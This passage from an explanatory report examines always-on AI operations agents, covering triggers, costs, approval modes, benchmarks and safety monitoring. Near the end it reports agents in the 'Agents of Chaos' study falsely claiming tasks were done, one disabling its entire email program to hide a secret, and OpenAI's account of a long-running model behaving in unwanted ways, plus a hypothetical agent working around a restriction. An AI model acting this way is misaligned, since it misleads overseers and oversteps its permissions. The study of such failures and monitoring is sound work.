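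Software makes it easier to keep the defects log from going unused. If the tool that restarts a sensor also adds a line to the shared list, an agent can't restart a sensor without recording it. The 14 stuck gauges would then have produced 14 entries, and a simple rule could have raised an alarm at the third.

The part of a shift handover that applies most directly to agents is the check by the incoming side. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides a handover into preparation by the outgoing staff, an exchange between the two sides, and cross-checking by the incoming staff as they take responsibility. In hospitals, the receiver's summary helps show whether they have understood. A language model can write a fluent summary of a false note, so its operator should have it test the note's claims. If the note reports that logging is on, the new agent can make a harmless entry and see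 whether it appears in the log. Kubernetes controllers also check the current state of the system.

A new watcher can also help by not sharing the previous one's assumptions. Software agents may not get this benefit, because two instances of the same model are likely to overlook the same things. If one instance decides that a strange login is harmless, the next will probably agree, especially after reading the first one's explanation. The operator could use a different model for some shifts, or have the new agent look at the raw logs before it reads its predecessor's conclusions.

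## Always-on AI agents in operations and security, 2024 to 2026

Since 2025, cloud companies have sold AI agents that investigate outages, check systems at set times and look for security flaws. Most of these agents run only when an alarm, a schedule or a person starts them, and they stop when the job is done, although the companies often describe them as always on, which suggests a maintenance goal.

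### What "always available" means

Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed its DevOps Agent in late 2025 (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026). When the product became generally available in March 2026, AWS (2026) described it as an "always-available operations teammate". An AWS vice president said that agents of this kind "operate continuously until they achieve their objectives" (Help Net Security, *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*, 2026), which describes an achievement goal. The agent is available at any time, but a person or another system has to call it.

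According to AWS's documentation page *Autonomous incident response*, a ticketing system, a message from a monitoring tool or a person's typed description of the problem can start an investigation. The agent then plans the investigation, collects findings, determines a root cause and offers to write a plan for fixing it.

The call can pass through several hands. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes the chain that AWS recommends for firewall problems:

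- A monitoring service raises an alarm.
- A notification service passes the alarm to a small program.
- The program fetches a secret key from a third service and signs the alarm with it.
- The program sends the signed alarm to the agent's web address, and the agent starts work.

Five services have to work for this to succeed, including the one that runs the program and the one that receives the message. If each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 99.5% of the time and is down for about 3.6 hours a month. The notification service retries failed deliveries, so many of these outages would only delay the alarm. The chain responds only to problems that someone has written an alarm for.

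An outage often sets off many alarms at once, so the agent sorts them before investigating. It compares each new incident with the investigations under way, typically those from the last 20 minutes, and either starts a new investigation or links the incident to an existing one. Linking avoids dozens of duplicate investigations, but it could also hide an intrusion that begins during an outage in the same part of the system if the agent wrongly links the two. People can see why the agent linked two incidents and can separate them.

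AWS also sells its most demanding customers a service in which its engineers respond to critical alarms within five minutes. A guide on AWS re:Post, the company's community site, explains how to start the agent on the same alarms, so that it investigates while the engineers contact the customer.

In December 2026, AWS announced a successor called AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), a machine-written summary of a conference speech. The new agent can also review changes before they reach customers.

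### Five kinds of run

These products can do more than investigate incidents. In June 2026, AWS began letting customers write "custom agents" and run them on a schedule, for example to produce a daily report on a database's health. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running) responds to alerts and carries out scheduled tasks. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent on one's own computer, uses "heartbeats" to start an agent turn at regular intervals.

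| Kind of run | What starts it | What ends it | What lasts between runs | What it may do without approval | How people can tell that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent: investigation | A ticket, an alarm or a person | A root cause, and a plan if someone wants one | A map of the customer's systems, and lessons from past investigations | Read data, post findings and propose a fix | No findings arrive on a ticket |
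| AWS DevOps Agent: custom agent | A schedule or a person | It finishes, it times out or someone cancels it | Its instructions and a history of runs | Whatever its assigned tools allow | A report is missing, or someone opens the history |
| Azure SRE Agent: incident response plan | An alert | A fix, or a proposed fix | Memory of patterns in earlier work | By default, anything its permissions cover | An alert has no analysis attached |
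| Azure SRE Agent: scheduled task | A schedule | A report, and sometimes a fix | The same memory, and the same conversation if the operator chooses | By default, anything its permissions cover | Someone looks at the task dashboard |
| OpenClaw: heartbeat | A timer, every 30 minutes by default | A reply, or a time limit | The conversation, a checklist and memory files | Whatever its owner has given it access to | Someone looks at an indicator or asks for the last heartbeat |

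Each of these runs is a bounded task without a standing goal, and only a schedule, an alarm rule or a file lasts beyond it. The AWS product also keeps what the agent has learned. According to AWS, it maintains an up-to-date map of how the customer's services depend on one another and turns past investigations into reusable skills. These help the next run but don't start it, so they resemble a handover log more than a goal.

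OpenClaw comes closest to a standing agent. By default, every heartbeat runs in the agent's main conversation, so the agent can still see earlier exchanges. It is instructed to read the checklist, follow it and otherwise report that nothing needs attention. If the owner writes "keep the website online" on the checklist, the agent receives that maintenance goal again every 30 minutes and pursues it with a continuous memory. Nous Research's Hermes Agent has a similar feature. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* contrasts it with ordinary scheduled jobs, which start a fresh session each time. Hermes receives the instruction only when it is idle, so a long piece of work postpones the check.

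### The price of remembering

Each heartbeat in OpenClaw's main conversation sends the model the whole history, which OpenClaw estimates at about 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, which would cost about $1,750 a year at $1 per million tokens. OpenClaw can also run each heartbeat in a fresh session with no history, which takes 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per heartbeat and would cost $35 to $88 a year.

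The saving is large, so many owners will presumably leave the history out. A heartbeat without the history can't connect today's odd email with one from last week unless the agent wrote something about the earlier email in a file that the heartbeat reads. Defenders face the same choice between long memory and affordable checks when an intruder is patient, and here the owner makes it with one line in a settings file.

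Microsoft also encourages customers to run the agent less. dchelupati (2026), a Microsoft employee, writes in *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent* that each investigation consumes tokens, and recommends starting with a few alert sources. If someone schedules a task to run more often than every 30 minutes for longer than a day, Microsoft displays a cost warning, which the customer can ignore. According to Microsoft, schedules on its Foundry platform, where customers build their own agents, can't run more often than every five minutes.

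These defaults are sensible for a daily health check, but they mean that scheduled runs can't be the main defence against an attacker who needs only a few minutes.

### What scheduled runs do well

Some upkeep is well suited to a schedule. Web servers prove their identity with digital certificates that expire on a known date, and a forgotten renewal can take a site offline. AWS's examples of custom agents include a certificate checker. The version in *Executing custom agents* looks for certificates that expire within 7 days, and another AWS example uses 30 days.

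If the checker runs once a week, the 7-day window leaves only one run that can flag each certificate before it expires, so one failed run can let a certificate lapse. The 30-day window leaves at least four. If each run has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that a certificate goes unflagged falls from 1 in 20 to at most 1 in 160,000. As with the rover's battery checks, this works because the designer knows in advance how quickly the condition can fail. It also requires somebody to read the reports and renew the certificates.

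*Are we ready to open the lines?*, a guide from AWS re:Post (2026), turns a maintenance goal into a daily check. A financial company wants to keep its telephone contact centre working, so one agent checks each morning whether the centre is ready to open. This gives the agent a checkable end state and can find faults before customers are waiting, but a fault later in the day would still need an alarm. The company is a composite of several, so the example shows a design rather than a result.

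Scheduled runs handle drift less well. A sample prompt in Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks* tells the agent to compare today's spending with the seven-day average and flag any group of resources where it has risen by more than 20%. Like the 30-day average in the customer records example, this comparison can miss slow growth. If spending grows 4% a day, it stays about 17% above the seven-day average, so the agent never has to flag it.

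An agent built on a language model may catch problems its prompt doesn't mention. Microsoft's page describes the agent noticing that errors have risen by 15% in a day but are still below the alarm threshold, or that storage will run out in three days at the current rate. An ordinary fixed rule would report these only if someone had written it to. This is Microsoft's own description of what the agent can do, with no figures for how often it does it, so an operator who cares about slow growth still has reason to put a fixed baseline in the prompt.

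### Acting without approval

In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. The mode is separate from the agent's permissions, so even an autonomous agent has to request temporary access from a person when it lacks permission for something.

According to Microsoft, incident response plans started in Review mode by default in March 2026, and a global setting limited how much autonomy any plan could have. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default, and the global setting applied only to plans with no mode of their own. Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents (those that affect real customers) and for security alerts, so the default conflicts with its recommendation in those cases.

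Microsoft advises starting in Review mode, watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switching to Autonomous where people consistently approve them. This gives stronger evidence for the kinds of proposals that come up often. If people have approved all ten proposals for the same kind of fix, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad proposals is still about 26%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 approvals in a row. Ten may be enough for restarting a test server, because a bad restart wastes a minute and someone can fix it.

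The approval step, with its Approve and Deny buttons, also applies only to operations on Azure's infrastructure, such as restarting a service. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post messages without asking, based on its instructions and its own reasoning. Unlike most restarts, an email that leaks a customer's records can't be undone. Microsoft provides other controls for such actions, but the operator has to set them up.

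AWS gives its investigating agent less control. The agent writes a plan for people to review, with steps for making the change, checking that it worked and undoing it if necessary. It can also write the plan as instructions for another agent, such as AWS's coding agent Kiro. If the operator lets that second agent start by itself, an alarm can lead to a change with no person involved in between.

According to MarketBeat's summary, Delta Air Lines' chief architect told the December conference that the airline's agents work under human supervision and that Delta has built a switch that can cut off traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch works only while something keeps computing the scores, so Delta has taken on a small maintenance goal to run its agents safely.

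### Agents that look for security flaws

The AWS Security Agent runs penetration tests, simulated attacks that show where a real attacker could get in. Companies often buy these tests once or twice a year, and new software goes untested in between. AWS claims its agent can finish in one or two days a test that otherwise takes two to six weeks, which would make it practical to test after each major change.

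In June 2026, AWS previewed AWS Continuum, a larger set of tools that also validates and repairs the flaws it finds. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*, Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says many vendors are moving toward a loop of scanning, validating, fixing and verifying, though she thinks the market is still at an early stage of adopting it.

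This loop keeps the software free of known exploitable flaws through repeated achievements. It can work because a flaw stays in the code until someone repairs it, so a scan that misses it today can find it tomorrow. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password leaves no flaw in the code, so finding that intruder requires monitoring what users do. A company that scans its software every night may still have nobody doing that monitoring.

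### Silence by default

A monitoring program raises an alarm when an expected heartbeat doesn't arrive, but OpenClaw's heartbeat is silent by default when all is well. A timer wakes the agent, and if nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed OK message that OpenClaw hides by default. OpenClaw also sends nothing to the owner's phone or chat program until the owner chooses a destination. With both defaults in place, an owner who isn't looking at the OpenClaw screen hears nothing whether all is well, the agent has stopped, or the agent has found a problem.

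The owner can change this by turning on the OK messages in one channel. But a person may soon stop reading 48 messages a day, so it would be better to send them to a program that raises an alarm when the messages stop.

OpenClaw also skips heartbeats in several situations that an owner might not expect:

- The agent is busy with other work, in which case the heartbeat waits.
- The owner has set active hours, and the time is outside them. An owner who sets them from 08:00 to 08:00, meaning all day, gets no heartbeats at all.
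- The checklist file exists but is empty.

The last of these matters because the agent can edit its own checklist if the owner tells it to. An agent that tidies away every finished item could leave the file empty and so end its own checks, without anyone deciding to end them. (If the file is missing altogether, the heartbeats continue.)

Microsoft's dashboard for scheduled tasks is more informative, listing each task as on, off, ended or failed, with the times of its last and next runs. A task can have an end date or a maximum number of runs, so a daily health check limited to 30 runs stops after a month. The dashboard then lists it as "Ended", but somebody still has to check the dashboard to see that.

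### Vendors' figures for faster repair

The vendors' evidence is mostly about speed. AWS claims that its DevOps Agent resolves incidents three to five times faster. It also reports that the agent helped one customer, WGU, resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. This is a single investigation, described on AWS's product page and compared with an estimate, so it shows that the agent can help but not how much it usually helps.

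Uptime also depends on how often outages happen. Total downtime is the number of outages multiplied by their average length, so if agents cut the average outage from 120 minutes to 28, total downtime would still rise if there were more than about 4.3 times as many outages.

In a survey reported by New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring, 94% of leaders rated AI-written code as better at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents after deployment. New Relic benefits from the impression that AI-written code needs more monitoring, and its announcement doesn't give the size of the increase. Still, if incidents do become more frequent, a company that uses AI both to write and to repair its software could report excellent repair times while its customers see no improvement.

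### What repair benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks such as IBM's ITBench, Microsoft's AIOpsLab, and SREGym test how an agent deals with faults in a running computer system. In AIOpsLab, a program deliberately breaks part of an online application, and the agent has to detect, locate, explain or repair the fault. These are achievement tasks, and they match well the job of an agent started by an alarm, which also has to find and fix a particular fault.

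Repair tests are much less informative about whether an agent can keep an application running. A typical test begins around the time of the fault and ends soon after the repair, so it includes no quiet weeks in which an agent could stop checking or raise false alarms. It also ends too early to show whether a repair caused trouble a week later. Suppose agent A repairs 90% of the faults assigned to it but notices only half of those that occur, while agent B repairs 60% and notices 90%. Left in charge of a system, A would fix 45% of the faults and B would fix 54%, but a repair test would rank A far ahead.

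Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, is closer to a maintenance goal. An agent runs a simulated vending machine over many days, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but Backlund and Petersson found that models that made a profit in some runs went badly wrong in others, for example by forgetting orders or misreading when deliveries had arrived, and then seldom recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the same in their simulations of homeostatic goals. Newer models have since earned much more on a revised version of the test, so the early failures are a poor guide to current systems.

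Vending-Bench scores agents by money, so an agent whose machine stood empty for two weeks can still get the top score if it sells enough in the other weeks. The benchmark therefore tests long-run average performance, which suits a business but provides little evidence of whether an agent can maintain conditions that must never fail.

The software benchmark SWE-CI (2026) has agents make a long series of changes to a codebase, taken from a real project's history. A quick fix in an early round may get in the way of a later change, which benchmarks that test one change at a time can't detect. SWE-CI thus measures whether each task leaves the code fit for the next one, which is the end-state condition that the pump's agents needed. But it gives agents each task in turn, so it doesn't test whether they would notice that something needs doing.

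### Two weeks with agents that never switch off

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed independent account of what happens when agents stay on in a less controlled setting. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email, a chat server, a memory, the ability to run commands, and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

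Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and some agents had no working schedule for the first few days. A new version of OpenClaw fixed part of the problem midway through the study. Until then, the supposedly autonomous agents depended on a person to notice that nothing had happened and restart a job or send a message such as "check email".

Even after the repair, the agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue goals of their own. An agent that was setting up an email account could have put the remaining steps on its checklist and worked through them, one heartbeat at a time. Instead, the agents, including one whose owner had told it to act autonomously, usually asked people for detailed instructions. This is modest evidence that a timer and a memory weren't enough to turn the models of early 2026 into agents with standing goals. The sample is small, though, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge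 that the technical faults may explain some of the passivity.

The agents were also poor at ending processes. One of the eleven case studies describes agents that wasted resources by looping and processes that had no stopping condition. This can happen with an ordinary request. If someone asks to be told when a file changes, an agent might start a small program that checks the file every minute and never give it a reason to stop. The user gave the agent an achievement goal, but the agent created an endless process that nobody wants or monitors.

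A time limit on an agent may not stop work the agent has already started. By default, OpenClaw stops a heartbeat after ten minutes, but a program that the agent started separately may keep running. AWS likewise warns that actions already in progress may still finish after someone cancels a custom agent. A task is bounded only if its limits apply to everything it starts.

In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. One agent tried to protect a secret it had received by email. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program. It didn't properly check whether the secret was gone, and the secret might still have been readable. A scheduler that accepts such a report would mark the task as done, and the next task would start from false information. Testing the actual state, as a Kubernetes controller does on every pass, avoids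 this error.

Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a six-level scale of autonomy. Agents at that level can carry out defined tasks but can't reliably recognise when a situation is beyond them and hand it to a person. Level 3 requires that ability, which matters a great deal in an agent that works while its owner sleeps.

The study shows which failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses. They also describe failed attempts, such as a request to help fake an email's sender, which the agent refused. Several problems, including the missing tool for deleting emails, came from the setup rather than the models.

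### When runs get longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited use inside the company of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed, and the company paused access to it.

One of OpenAI's explanations is that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, a model has a 61% chance of getting through a test of 5,000 actions (100 tasks of 50 actions each) without a serious mistake, and so passing. In a single run of 10,000 actions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one serious mistake.

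More tests would solve that problem, but OpenAI also warns that long runs can go wrong in ways that tests of shorter runs may miss. In a hypothetical case, an agent that has failed 40 times with the permitted method might start looking for a way around the restriction. A test that stops after ten attempts would miss this, however many times it was run.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, and gave users a better view of its actions and more control over them. It also added monitoring of each run's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords, later connect to an outside server, and then send data over that connection. A monitor that judges each action separately might allow all three, while one that checks the whole sequence can recognise a leak. The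 same reasoning applies to detecting an intruder who takes one small step a day.

The tasks in OpenAI's account were difficult, open-ended problems. Solving a problem is an achievement goal, however long it takes, so an operator can't assume that an agent is low-risk because its task has an end. Over several days, an agent has time to drift, meet obstacles nobody planned for and do something irreversible, so such a task needs a time limit as much as a success test.

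In the same post, OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so a company also needs close monitoring and the ability to intervene, pause or go back to an earlier version. Unlike the tests, which can be finished before release, the monitoring has to continue for as long as anyone uses the model.
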